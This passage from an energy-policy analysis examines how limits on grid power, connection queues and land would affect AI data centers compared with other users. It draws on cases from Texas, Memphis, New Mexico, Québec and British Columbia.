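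*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of nine grid operators in North America, Europe and Japan. Six already had connections or agreements that allow the operator to cut a large user's supply, and the other three were planning or discussing them. PJM's scheme, Connect and Manage, lets large users without their own power plants connect without waiting for grid upgrades. By May 2026, ERCOT had approved two arrangements in which a data center shares a site with an existing power plant. When ERCOT gives the order, the data center has 30 minutes to cut its use or switch to backup power, so that the plant's full output can go to the grid.

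Data centers usually aim to be available at least 99.999 percent of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A site that loses grid power for 22 hours needs backup generators, batteries or work it can postpone. Developers can pause training and restart from the latest saved copy of the model. They can't delay customers' requests in the same way, although another site may be able to handle them. SemiAnalysis nonetheless expects on-site generation to become more common than flexible use of the grid.

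These deals let developers get around a shortage of power lines or of electricity at peak hours, but a government that wanted less computing could refuse to offer them.

### Batteries

A battery can power a site through a cut-off, but it makes no electricity, so it can't replace a missing supply. A 1 GW site needs 4 gigawatt-hours of storage to run on batteries through a four-hour peak. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $1 billion, or 2 to 2.5 percent of the site's capital cost on the IEA's figures.

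Batteries also help with the sudden swings in power demand when thousands of chips start or stop a calculation together. The IEA describes an AI training facility whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine derived from a jet engine takes about five minutes to start and reach full output, so batteries have to supply the power in the meantime. Data centers had about 5 GW of dedicated battery storage in 2025, not counting the units that cover brief outages, and the IEA expects 20 to 25 GW by 2030.

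### Running chips below full power

A chip's power use rises faster than its speed, because running it faster generally requires a higher voltage. An operator can therefore cap the power each chip draws and lose relatively little speed. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried this on an older generation of GPUs and cut energy use by 12 to 15 percent, while jobs took about 3 percent longer.

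Because the GPUs used less energy over a slightly longer time, each drew roughly 15 to 18 percent less power. GPUs use only about 40 percent of a site's power, so the whole site would save 6 or 7 percent. If power is what limits the site, the owner can use that saving to run about 7 percent more chips, each 3 percent slower, and get about 4 percent more computing. A site limited by its supply of chips would just lose 3 percent of its computing. The cap is free to set up and takes effect at once, but it can't make up for a large loss of power.

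### More efficient chips

Better chips offer much more. Matsuoka calculates that Nvidia's Rubin generation moves about 2.2 times as much data to and from memory per watt as the H100, which came out about four years earlier. Memory speed usually limits how fast a model generates answers, so an owner who replaced every H100 with Rubin chips could serve roughly twice as many customers with the same power. Training depends more on arithmetic, where the gain per watt may differ.

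When power is scarce, owners have a reason to replace old chips before they wear out. In Matsuoka's model, replacement pays when the new chip earns a larger margin per watt:

b_new × (p − c_new) > b_old × (p − c_old)

Here b is the amount of data a chip moves per watt, and p is the price customers pay per unit of data moved. The new chip's cost, c_new, includes its purchase price, while the old chip's cost, c_old, covers only running costs because the owner has already paid for it. A big enough advantage in b can justify scrapping a chip that still makes money.

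But most of this progress would happen even without a limit on power. If a developer would have bought the same new chips anyway, a 20 percent power cut still leaves it 20 percent behind where it would have been. The developer can offset the limit only by replacing more chips than it had planned to. Those extra chips need a lot of memory, so a developer that buys them runs into the memory shortage.

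### Spreading training over several sites

A developer that can't get 1 gigawatt of power at one site may be able to get 200 megawatts at each of five. During training, each site uses a different batch of data to calculate how the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) should change. The sites then combine their results and start the next batch with the same updated model.

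The difficulty is the amount of data to exchange. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds to send over a link that carries 10 terabits per second. If each batch takes 20 seconds to calculate, waiting for the transfer adds 8 percent to the training time. Developers can reduce the delay by sending results while the next calculation runs, or by exchanging results less often, though the model may then learn a little less from each batch.

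Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers. Splitting training this way costs more in fiber-optic lines and engineering, and the lines take time to build. It lets developers get around a limit on the size of one site or on the power available in one county, but not a limit on total power, because five 200-megawatt sites still need 1 gigawatt.

### What on-site power costs

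A power plant at the data center can replace grid power, while the other options stretch a limited supply of it. When xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. It scaled down the turbines after the grid connection grew to 150 megawatts.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an independent power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, which would add 10 to 12.5 percent to the capital cost of an advanced site. The plant needs more capacity than the data center uses because turbines break down and need maintenance. A turbine is typically available 85 to 95 percent of the time, and the IEA calculates that a 1 GW site without a grid connection needs roughly 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators, or more, to be as reliable as the grid.

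The spare machines raise the cost of each megawatt-hour. For American sites whose turbines are available 85 percent of the time, the IEA estimates a cost of $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, including fuel and the plant. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, estimates $100 to $165 for all on-site technologies. The table adds these prices to Epoch AI's cost model for a 1 GW site.

| On-site power | Price per MWh | Extra cost per year | Rise in total cost |
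|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the grid price | $167 | $0.6 billion | 7% |
| Three times the grid price | $250 | $1.2 billion | 14% |
| Rabobank | $100–165 | $0.1–0.6 billion | 1–7% |
| IEA, less reliable turbines | $180–220 | $0.7–1.0 billion | 8–11% |

Few developers would abandon a site over 7 or even 14 percent when the alternative is to wait years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a developer could pay for its power plant with 20 days of revenue. They assume that each gigawatt brings in $100 billion a year at a 90 percent profit margin. If a gigawatt brought in only $10 billion a year, the annual margin over Epoch AI's cost estimate would be $1.5 billion. Paying for the plant would then take more than three years, which is still acceptable for a plant that lasts decades.

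Other industries can't afford to generate their own power. An aluminum smelter that needs power at $40 per megawatt-hour won't make its own for $180. A general shortage of grid power may therefore lead AI developers to generate their own while other users go without, which lowers the selectivity ratio.

On-site gas power is too expensive in Europe. The IEA estimates that it costs $190 to $300 per megawatt-hour there, while industrial users of the grid pay an average of $150. That is why nearly all such projects are in the United States. Ireland's grid operator has nevertheless required large new data centers to provide generators on site or nearby since December 2025.

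### How much on-site power, and how soon?

Forecasts of on-site power differ widely. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation by 2030. Because some of the generators would be spares, that would serve 9 to 20 GW of demand. In the United States, on-site gas would cover 6 to 13 percent of the growth in data center capacity.

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI sites, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Allowing for the same spare capacity, 75 GW of generators would serve 44 to 58 GW of demand, more than all the world's AI data centers used at the end of 2025.

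Timing explains part of the gap. The IEA published its report in April, before most of the second-quarter orders, and some of the equipment won't be running by 2030. Ordering equipment is also only an early step in building a power plant. Using satellite images from February 2026 that covered 50 GW of planned on-site plants, the IEA found that construction hadn't started on 75 percent of that capacity. Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW of American computing to be running on its own power by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis also sells its order data to clients in the industry, and its writers were early supporters of on-site gas. For these reasons, the IEA's lower range is the safer guide to 2030, though orders on this scale make the upper end of that range more likely than the lower end.

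The sources also disagree about whether building an on-site plant is faster than connecting to the grid. The IEA warns that it may take just as long, because of the wait for turbines, permits and pipelines. Holbrook and colleagues think it is often faster for very large sites. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in equipment. Rabobank gives 90 days for fuel cells and three to seven years for the largest turbines.

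Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction rather than by burning it. Nebius, a cloud company, replaced the gas-burning plant it had planned for a New Jersey site with 328 megawatts of fuel cells, partly to save time. Fuel cells respond slowly to sudden swings in demand, so they need supercapacitors, which store and release small amounts of energy very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter, a planned Oracle campus in New Mexico, would need about 1,600 megawatts of supercapacitors for its 2,450 megawatts of fuel cells. The largest existing supercapacitor installation they found was 58 megawatts.

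### Turbines, pipelines and air permits

The world's leading turbine makers can produce 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year, and buyers now wait five years or more. AI developers compete for those turbines with the utilities that supply everyone else, so a developer that leaves the grid can still slow the growth of the grid's supply. Some buyers take over another customer's place in the queue. One paid 16 percent more than the original price, or 46 percent more once all costs were included.

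Turbine shortages have pushed developers toward piston engines, which utilities rarely want. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will run on more than 500 of them. INNIO, which makes those engines, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year to about 10 GW by 2030. But an on-site plant still needs transformers, which take two to three years to arrive on average, and electricians, whom the data center also needs.

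The plant also needs gas, and other customers may already have bought the capacity of a nearby pipeline. A developer in Texas can build its own connecting pipeline with little more than state approval, which helps explain why Texas attracts so many of these projects. The pipeline for Project Jupiter crosses New Mexico and needs federal approval. Its builder had promised gas by August 15, 2026, but the route had not been approved by then. The company now says gas will arrive in February 2027, while Holbrook and colleagues expect April or May.

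Air permits are the obstacle that governments control most directly. A gas plant that would emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year if it ran nonstop generally faces a full federal review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with good pollution controls reaches that threshold at about 259 megawatts. The threshold is lower where the air is already dirty, such as in Dallas and Houston, where it is 25 tons. By the same arithmetic, a plant there would reach the threshold at about 26 megawatts.

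Developers try to keep emissions just below the threshold. Project Jupiter's developer first applied for permits for two separate gas plants, and asked for an emissions limit of 248.9 tons on one of them. New Mexico's environment department decided that it couldn't enforce limits so close to the threshold, so the developer lowered both plants' limits to 245 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, the department agreed to hold a hearing. The developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and applied again with fuel cells, which would emit about 92 percent less. In August the state's supreme court suspended the new application.

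xAI had an easier time by crossing a state line. Its second Memphis data center is in Tennessee, a few hundred meters from Mississippi, and its power plant is on the Mississippi side. Mississippi let the company run turbines there for up to a year without an air permit, a decision that opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

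## Do limits on new grid connections and land fall harder on AI?

The best argument that a general limit can affect AI more than other users is that data centers account for a much larger share of new electricity demand than of existing use. A cut in total supply would fall almost entirely on other users, but a limit on new connections alone would fall far more on AI, at least in theory.

### Existing use and new use

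Suppose again that AI uses 2 units of electricity and everyone else uses 98. Over the next five years each group plans to add 5 units, which would bring AI to 7 and everyone else to 103. The government then allows only half of the new connections, and each group adds 2.5 units. AI ends up with 4.5 units, 36 percent below plan, and everyone else ends up with 100.5 units, 2.4 percent below plan, which gives a selectivity ratio of about 15.

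The ratio is this high because 71 percent of the power in AI's plan is new (5 of 7 units), compared with 5 percent for everyone else (5 of 103). The ratio would be the same whether the government blocked a tenth of each group's new connections or all of them. Other users would also lose one kilowatt-hour for each one that AI loses, compared with about 90 in the earlier example of a cut in total supply.

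A slower queue for grid connections delays AI's growth but doesn't cap it. If connections continue at half the planned pace, AI takes ten years instead of five to reach 7 units.

### How much of the growth comes from data centers?

The best current estimate is that data centers will account for about 55 percent of the growth in American peak electricity demand between 2025 and 2030. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) adds up the forecasts of American utilities and grid operators. Together, these show peak demand growing by 166 GW, with roughly 90 GW from data centers, about 30 GW from factories, 10 GW from oil, gas and mining, and 30 GW from everything else, including electric cars and heating. No public utility forecast lists AI separately.

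Wilson and colleagues think the data center figure is about 25 GW too high, because market analysts expect growth of no more than about 65 GW. With that correction, data centers' share falls to 46 percent. Smith and colleagues estimate a share of about a third, but they use a different model and measure electricity use over the whole year, not at the peak.

Requests for connections are exaggerated partly because they are easy to make. In Texas, a company could join the queue by filling out an information form, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. ERCOT published a forecast of 368 GW of peak demand in 2032, more than four times the record of 85.5 GW, but its officials say the forecast is wrong. Severin Borenstein said developers routinely file duplicate requests with several utilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026).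 McKinsey's *Powering AI* found that requests from large users add up to nine times the demand it expects from data centers in 2030, and that even the contracted and high-confidence projects add up to twice that demand.

But utilities have also underestimated demand growth. In 2022 they expected peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, whereas Wilson and colleagues put the growth at 25 GW.

The exaggeration has little effect on the selectivity ratio. American data centers used a little over 200 TWh in 2025, according to *AI for AI*. At the 80 percent load factor (average use divided by peak use) that Duke Energy assumes for large new customers, that is a peak of roughly 30 GW. If data centers add 90 GW, 75 percent of their planned demand is new, compared with about 9 percent for other users. Cutting new connections by the same percentage for all users would give a ratio of about 8.5. If data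 centers add only 65 GW, the ratio is still 7.7. The ratio for AI alone would probably be higher, since AI is growing faster than other computing.

Exaggerated forecasts matter more when a government decides how many connections to allow. If it cuts the planned 166 GW to 141 GW, but demand would have grown by only 141 GW anyway, the cut removes only projects that nobody would have built. Utilities expect electricity use to grow by 5.7 percent a year to 2030, while the US Energy Information Administration expects only 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.6 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

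### How a connection queue works

Grid operators keep separate queues for power plants and for large users, but the steps are similar. The developer applies, and engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new project attached. If a line or transformer would overload, they estimate the cost of replacing it. If the developer decides to continue, engineers do a second study to work out how to physically connect the project. The two sides then sign an agreement, and the utility builds the upgrades.

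A project that drops out of the queue can disrupt the projects behind it, because their studies assumed its upgrades would be built. Engineers may then have to repeat those studies. Works in Progress describes a wind farm that was already running when a withdrawal raised its share of upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million. Grid operators increasingly study projects in groups, so one withdrawal matters less. ERCOT's first group, "Batch Zero", is open only to projects that already have land and financing.

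The published national waiting times are for power plants. Plants that started operating in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that started in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Just reaching a signed connection agreement took a median of well over three years in 2025, the American Public Power Association reported from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data. Only 13 percent of the capacity that applied for connection between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025. ITIF's *Four Reasons New AI Data Centers Won’t Overwhelm the Electricity Grid* cites a wait of eight years in PJM, without specifying whether the projects were power plants or data centers.

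Federal policy currently aims to shorten waits for grid connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large users. These rules cover factories as well as data centers, according to ConstructConnect's *FERC Orders Electric Grid Operators to Improve Speed-to-Power for Data Centers*. A government that wanted longer waits would have to reverse this policy.

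### Who gets the connections that remain?

In the example, AI got half of the 5 units that the government still allowed. If the government had auctioned those units, AI developers could have bought all 5. AI would then have lost nothing, while everyone else would have lost all of their growth and ended up 4.9 percent below plan.

| AI's share of the remaining 5 units | AI's shortfall | Others' shortfall | Selectivity ratio |
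|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal cuts) | 36% | 2.4% | 14.7 |
| 70% | 21% | 3.4% | 6.3 |
| 90% | 7% | 4.4% | 1.6 |
| 100% (AI outbids everyone) | 0% | 4.9% | 0 |

AI has to get about 94 percent of the remaining connections for the ratio to fall to 1. So even a limit that heavily favors AI can take a larger percentage from AI than from others. The 70 percent row is a rough guess at what a first-come, first-served queue might produce, based on data centers' share of the large projects asking to connect in Texas, which is about 70 percent.

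The economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways of sharing out a scarce good in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity to Those Who Need It Most?* (1977). In a simple version of the model, a person buys

x = A − B × λ × p + ε

Here p is the price, and A and B are constants. The person's need, ε, is above zero for people who need more than average. The last term, λ, is how much an extra dollar matters to the person. It averages 1 and is higher for the poor. Ideally, everyone would get the average amount plus ε. Equal rations ignore differences in need. A price takes account of need, but it also gives too much to people who hardly notice the expense. Measured by the average squared error, the price system does better when

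variance of ε > (B × p)² × variance of λ

Prices therefore work better when needs differ a lot and wealth differs little. Rationing works better when needs are similar and wealth is unequal.

The model is about consumers, so it applies only loosely to companies. An AI developer may bid high because it would put the connection to more valuable use than a factory would, which is why Works in Progress recommends auctions. It may also bid high because investors have given it a lot of money. In either case, the auction won't slow AI much.

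Weitzman's rations are equal shares, whereas applicants in a queue wait and receive connections in order of arrival. Waiting is expensive for AI developers because chips age quickly. If a developer has bought $30 billion of computers that last five years, each year they sit idle wastes about $6 billion. By the same calculation, the owner of a $4 billion smelter that lasts 30 years would lose about $130 million a year. A developer can avoid most of this waste by ordering chips later, though rivals may pull ahead in the meantime.

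Developers can also get around a queue by buying connection rights from someone else. McKinsey describes small firms that try to secure these rights and then sell the project to a richer company. Developers can buy existing connections too, as TeraWulf did at the Hawesville smelter. In the example with equal cuts, AI could make up its whole loss by buying 2.5 of the 98 units that other users already have, or about one unit in 39. Developers can also avoid the queue by generating power on site.

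Utilities' efforts to remove speculators also make money matter more. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, proposed that large customers with steady demand post collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt, with some exemptions. A 1 GW AI data center would have to post $1.5 billion, which is 3 to 4 percent of its capital cost on the IEA's figures. A smelter that uses 11 TWh a year would have to post about $1.9 billion, nearly half the cost of building the planned Oklahoma smelter.

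If electricity itself is scarce, existing customers have no protection from higher prices. *AI for AI* includes a scenario in which Texas adds no generating capacity while demand keeps growing. Solving its equations for the sixth year gives a wholesale price of about $50 per megawatt-hour, up from $30. Data centers' use rises from 8 to about 30 GW, while everyone else's falls from 55 to about 33 GW. Relative to what each group would have used at the old price, data centers lose 31 percent and others lose 50 percent, a ratio of 0.6. The model's assumptions exaggerate the loss to other users, because if they responded to prices as Kudela and colleagues found, a rise of this size would not halve their consumption. But the example shows that letting a data center connect doesn't guarantee enough power for everyone.

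### Factories, cars and power plants in the same line

Texas expects to account for about half of the country's growth in industrial electricity demand through 2030, including 8 GW for making hydrogen. A slower queue for grid connections there would delay industrial plants along with data centers. Slower queues would also delay chip factories, which need large connections. The first phase of TSMC's plant in Arizona will draw 200 MW. Delaying such factories might eventually slow AI, but only by reducing the supply of electronics to everyone.

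In California, data centers account for only about 30 percent of expected growth in peak demand to 2030. Electric transport accounts for 35 percent and electric heating and appliances for another 30 percent, according to Wilson and colleagues. Many users adding electric vehicles, heating or appliances already have a connection. A household can plug in a car without joining a queue for large users, so a limit on large connections would mostly not affect it. But a new housing development or bus depot needs a new connection, and a neighborhood where many people buy electric cars may need a bigger substation.

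Slowing the queue for power plants is a different policy from slowing the queue for users, though both are often called "the interconnection queue." At the end of June 2026, 1,919 GW of proposed generation and storage was waiting to connect. If fewer power plants connect, total supply falls short and every customer faces higher prices. PJM's customers paid $14.7 billion in one capacity auction, up from $2.2 billion in the previous one. Works in Progress reports that the bill would have been 63 percent lower if 30 percent of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue had connected. The two queues can also affect each other, because speculative requests from data centers take up utility engineers' time, as Utility Dive notes.

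Transmission lines connect both users and power plants, so blocking new lines limits both. The United States built 322 miles of new high-voltage lines in 2023 and 888 miles in 2024. A federal study done before the recent jump in demand forecasts found that the country needs about 5,000 miles a year. Planners choose the routes, regulators approve the spending, and customers pay through their bills. Some of the biggest projects are mainly for users other than data centers. For example, Texas has approved $10 billion for about 1,250 miles of lines to serve oil and gas production.

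A shortage of transmission lines also hurts customers who are already connected. When cheap power can't reach a city, the grid operator has to run more expensive plants nearby. This congestion and similar inefficiencies cost Americans $11.5 billion in 2023. The example with 2 and 98 units leaves out these costs to existing users, so it overstates how selective a limit on transmission would be.

Local limits on grid connections can affect data centers much more than national averages suggest. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) project in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* that fewer than ten regions worldwide will account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity demand from six large technology companies' data centers. But developers have already started looking elsewhere as power runs short in northern Virginia, Dallas and Phoenix.

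### Land

The price of land hardly affects the cost of a data center. At an assumed $50,000 an acre, the 875 acres of the Stargate campus in Abilene would cost $44 million, or 0.14 percent of the project's $32 billion cost. Even at $1 million an acre, the land would be less than 3 percent of the total. Land is a much larger part of the cost of a house or a farm, so a general tax on land would affect AI companies less than almost anyone else.

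A limit on the total area developers can build on would have the same problem. The Abilene campus needs about 0.7 acres per megawatt it will use, while a solar farm typically needs 5 to 10 acres per megawatt it can produce. If land were scarce and went to the highest bidder, data centers would get the land they need and solar developers would probably go without.

Paying more doesn't always get a developer permission to build. Most American cities and counties have zoning codes that list what owners may build in each district. If the code allows data centers, the developer mainly needs building and environmental permits. If it doesn't, the developer has to ask local officials to rezone the land or grant a special permit, which they can refuse, usually after public hearings. ITIF puts the average time to get permits at 6 to 18 months, compared with 20 to 54 months for design and construction.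 Slow permitting therefore adds less delay than a slow grid connection, but a refusal ends the project at that site.

Political opposition has made refusals more likely. The analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faced new risk after the November midterms, with the most at risk in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Much of that capacity may have been speculative. Most of the political pressure is for rules specific to data centers. A general rule, such as a cap on the size of any industrial building, would also stop warehouses and factories.

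A data center developer refused by one county can try others, and needs only one that has enough power and will approve the project. Homebuilders have less choice because people want to live near their jobs. Transmission lines are even more vulnerable to refusals because a line needs permission along its entire route, so one refusal can hold up power for every customer at the far end.

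## What happened when governments rationed an input to a single industry?

Under a general limit, prices, queues and local officials' decisions determine who goes without. A government can instead ration power to a specific industry. Québec and British Columbia, two Canadian provinces with cheap hydroelectricity, did this to cryptocurrency miners and later wrote separate rules for data centers. In each province, one government-owned utility sells most of the electricity, so a miner it turns away can rarely buy grid power from anyone else.

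### Québec's quota for miners

In 2017 the utility Hydro-Québec was trying to attract cryptocurrency miners. It advertised low rates and surplus power and helped firms find sites that already had grid capacity, according to *Pourvoi en contrôle judiciaire* (2026), a court petition by Hive and Bitfarms, two miners that came to Quebec. By June 2018 the utility had requests for several thousand megawatts and told the province's energy regulator that it couldn't serve them all. The regulator froze new applications while it wrote rules.

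In its final decision, the Régie de l'énergie (2019) put miners in their own customer class and reserved 300 MW for new projects. Existing miners kept the 368 MW that Hydro-Québec and several municipal utilities had already promised them. New miners had to cut their use by 95 percent during the 300 hours of highest winter demand.

Hydro-Québec wanted to auction the 300 MW. The regulator refused, kept the price at ordinary business rates and told the utility to score the applicants instead. Jobs, payroll and investment in Québec, all measured per megawatt, counted for 30 points each, and reuse of waste heat counted for the remaining 10.

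Hardly anyone took the power, and Dominique Neuman, a lawyer for two Cree organizations, told the regulator that the rest of the block had gone unallocated for lack of demand (Neuman (2021), in *Argumentation en Phase 3*). About 270 of the 300 MW were still available in late 2022, so requests for thousands of megawatts had led to only about 30 being taken. The quota explains little of that drop, because bitcoin was worth far less in 2019 than at its peak in late 2017, and many of the original requests were probably as speculative as those in the Texas queue. The scoring and the winter cut-offs may have deterred some of the other applicants.

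The regulator ordered a second attempt to allocate the remaining electricity, but Hydro-Québec delayed it until the province's power surplus was gone. In November 2022 the provincial government asked the regulator to keep electricity for strategic industries and the shift away from fossil fuels. Two months later the Régie de l'énergie's *Décision relative à la demande d'ordonnance de sauvegarde* (2023) suspended the allocation. Hydro-Québec had argued that allocating the electricity would be hard to reverse, because it could not connect a cryptocurrency miner and later tell it to close. The Cree First Nation of Waswanipi objected to treating all miners alike, because it wanted to use the heat from mining computers to warm greenhouses.

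In February 2026 Hydro-Québec turned from limiting how much electricity cryptocurrency miners could use to seeking to charge them more for it. Its *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026) proposed an average of 19.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for mining, subject to the regulator's approval. A large mine running nonstop now pays about 6.7 cents, based on the rates in Hive and Bitfarms' petition. The two companies say the increase would kill their industry in the province, and they have asked a court to annul the government decree behind it.

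### British Columbia's pause

In December 2022, British Columbia's cabinet ordered an 18-month pause on pending and new requests for large cryptocurrency mining connections. Miners had asked BC Hydro, the provincial utility, for about 16 TWh a year, enough for 1.5 million homes in a province where it serves 2 million. That averages about 1,800 MW, or 15 percent of the 12,000 MW that The Tyee's *How Will BC Power AI Revolution* (2025) gives as the province's power supply. BC Hydro's long-term plan had not allowed for this growth.

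The order named four large projects, two of which belonged to Conifex Timber, a forestry company that wanted to diversify into computing. Each would have drawn up to 150 MW. A smaller Conifex site had got further through the connection process and kept its place.

Utilities in British Columbia must serve customers without "undue discrimination", and Conifex sued, arguing that refusing customers because of what they do with their electricity broke that rule. The trial judge disagreed, ruling that a utility may treat customers differently if they use electricity differently. Cryptocurrency miners draw enormous amounts around the clock, and Conifex's projects alone would have used more than twice as much as any of BC Hydro's nine largest customer sites. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed the company's appeal in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in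 Council)* (2025). It considered only whether the cabinet had acted within its legal powers and did not judge the wisdom of the pause.

The judge's description of miners would also fit most AI data centers, so a government with similar laws could probably defend a similar pause on them. But the judge also thought that a complete moratorium would need new legislation, which the provincial legislature passed in May 2024. The first pause was meant to allow time to study the problem, and on the day it ran out the cabinet imposed another 18 months. In October 2025, less than three years after the first pause began, the province moved to make the ban permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canadian Province Moves to Limit AI Power Use, Ban Crypto Mining* (2025).

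Small cryptocurrency mines can still connect to ordinary distribution lines. The Government of British Columbia's *Cryptocurrency Power Regulation* (2024) covers every new high-voltage connection, but on distribution lines it applies only to mines of at least 2.5 or 5 MW, depending on the voltage.

Both provinces rationed growth, as a limit on new connections does, without cutting off existing miners. Québec's proposed rates are the first of these measures that would heavily affect mines already running.

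### Telling a miner from anyone else

An electricity meter records how much power a building draws and when, but not what the computers inside are doing. A mine and a data center may both draw a steady 30 MW, so both provinces have to rely on customers' declarations, backed by contracts and penalties.

The Québec regulator expected some companies to get power for one purpose and then use it for cryptocurrency mining, so it set an energy price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour for any unauthorized mining, including mining that replaced an approved use. By 2025 the penalty had risen to 18 cents, more than four times the normal energy charge for a large miner. The special rate for mining starts at 50 kilowatts of mining equipment, which makes it hard to avoid the rate by splitting a mine into small pieces, and it applies to a site that uses electricity "in whole or in part" for mining, according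 to Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026).

Hive and Bitfarms disputed Hive's classification as a cryptocurrency miner, telling the court that Hive sells computing power to outside buyers who do the mining. Hive still pays the mining rate at its 34.5 MW site in Lachute, so the argument hasn't worked so far. The same argument would be a more serious problem for limits on AI, because cloud companies really do rent out computers for customers to use as they like.

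In May 2024 Conifex told BC Hydro that its two blocked sites would serve AI companies instead of cryptocurrency mining, with no other change to its requests. The ban covered only projects "to mine cryptocurrency", so as worded it left AI sites free to apply. BC Hydro replied that restoring the projects to their old places in the queue would be impractical or even impossible. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia left that dispute to the utilities commission.

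Conifex could do this because it hadn't built anything yet. Most bitcoin miners use specialized chips that can do nothing else, so an inspector can recognize a working mine, and its owner can't easily switch the machines to other work. But the GPUs that train a language model can also simulate the weather or render a film, and their owner can switch between these tasks in minutes.

### British Columbia's cap on AI

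British Columbia then limited the power available to AI data centers specifically. Since February 2026, BC Hydro may offer them no more than 300 MW of new capacity over two years, and ordinary data centers no more than 100 MW. AI data centers can also use any of the 100 MW that ordinary ones don't take. Both limits fall by half in the third year. Applicants must compete for the power, and none may request more than 145 MW at one site.

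The Government of British Columbia's *Data Centre Facility and Hydrogen Production Facility Power Supply Regulation* (2026) defines an AI data center broadly, as one that uses at least 10 percent of its electricity for AI, including the associated data storage and cooling. A 100 MW site that uses 10 MW for AI therefore counts in full against the AI limit.

With a threshold of 50 percent, the owner of that site could run 49 MW of AI and still call it an ordinary data center. With a threshold of 10 percent, the owner could hide less than 10 MW, but the government could have to ration 90 MW of email, banking and storage to control 10 MW of AI.

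British Columbia can set a low threshold without much disruption because it has little conventional computing. The Tyee reported that the province's 12 notable conventional data centers and three more that had requested power would together draw less than 40 MW, well below their 100 MW limit. A single AI plan from the telecommunications company Bell Canada would use about 500 MW, more than both limits combined. The same threshold would be far more disruptive in Virginia, where large cloud campuses already mix AI with other work.

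The province also closed several of the gaps that developers use elsewhere. TeraWulf could buy the Hawesville smelter in Kentucky for its grid connection, but in British Columbia a company that buys an industrial site with 50 MW of power must still enter the competition to put a data center there, according to BC Hydro's *Questions and answers for 2026 Call for Demand* (2026). Developers also can't avoid the limit by asking a smaller utility to buy extra power from BC Hydro and resell it. If a building combines a data center with a vertical farm, the limit applies only to the data center's share of the power, which the applicant calculates.

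Projects below 10 MW are exempt. BC Hydro counts the phases of one project together, but a company can build separate small sites. Using Epoch AI's figures for cooling and a standard rack, a 9.9 MW site could hold at most about 6,000 GPUs, which is enough to serve customers. Bell planned its first two sites in the province at 7 MW each. A developer would need more than a hundred such sites to match a 1 GW campus, plus the fiber-optic lines to train a model across them.

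A developer can also generate its own power, which the law firm BLG's *Data centre regulation in British Columbia* (2026) identifies as the alternative when no grid power is available. Canada's federal limits on emissions from electricity may then restrict gas plants.

British Columbia limits each project to 145 MW. Neighboring Alberta had no comparable limit when its grid operator allowed 1,200 MW of large new connections until 2028, and two projects took all of it, one of them 970 MW. British Columbia's limit rules out a campus that large, and even its full three-year allowance for all data centers, 600 MW, wouldn't power a single 1 GW site. The province had planned to pick its first winners in September 2026, so there is no record yet of what companies do once they are connected.

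### Where the power went

In British Columbia, the mining pause took no electricity from other users, so the selectivity ratio has no upper limit. A better test is whether anyone else could use the power the miners didn't get.

Hydro-Québec expected to buy almost 3 TWh of extra electricity each winter from 2025. If cryptocurrency miners had taken the remaining 270 MW of the block reserved for them and run at full power except in the 300 hours of cut-offs, they would have used about 0.7 TWh over a four-month winter, increasing those purchases by almost a quarter. No mine was using that power yet, so canceling the block helped other customers mainly by avoiding an expense.

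British Columbia's case is less clear because BC Hydro's latest plan when the pause began showed a surplus until about 2031, so the pause protected future supply more than it relieved a present shortage. The 16 TWh probably overstates how much power it protected, because some of the projects counted had barely started the connection process. The province has since said it wants the power for mineral mines and natural gas facilities. Electricity suits this kind of reallocation because everyone on a grid uses the same product, though a factory still needs power lines in the right place.

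Part of the power may go to other computers. Hydro-Québec expects data centers' peak demand to grow from about 200 MW to about 1,000 MW by 2035, while mining stays at around 115 MW. The mining figure may exclude customers of municipal utilities, since Bitfarms alone reports 170 MW of capacity in the province. Even so, Québec is limiting mining while making room for data centers, and some of the new customers will be AI developers.

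### Who had friends in government

Miners were easy to ration partly because few people depended on them. Québec's scoring system was based on jobs and payroll per megawatt, the measures on which facilities with many machines and few workers do worst. In the decree behind the 2026 rates, the government ranked mining below data centers in both strategic value and economic benefits. Hydro-Québec's earlier campaign to sell power to miners gave them a complaint to take to court but no lasting protection.

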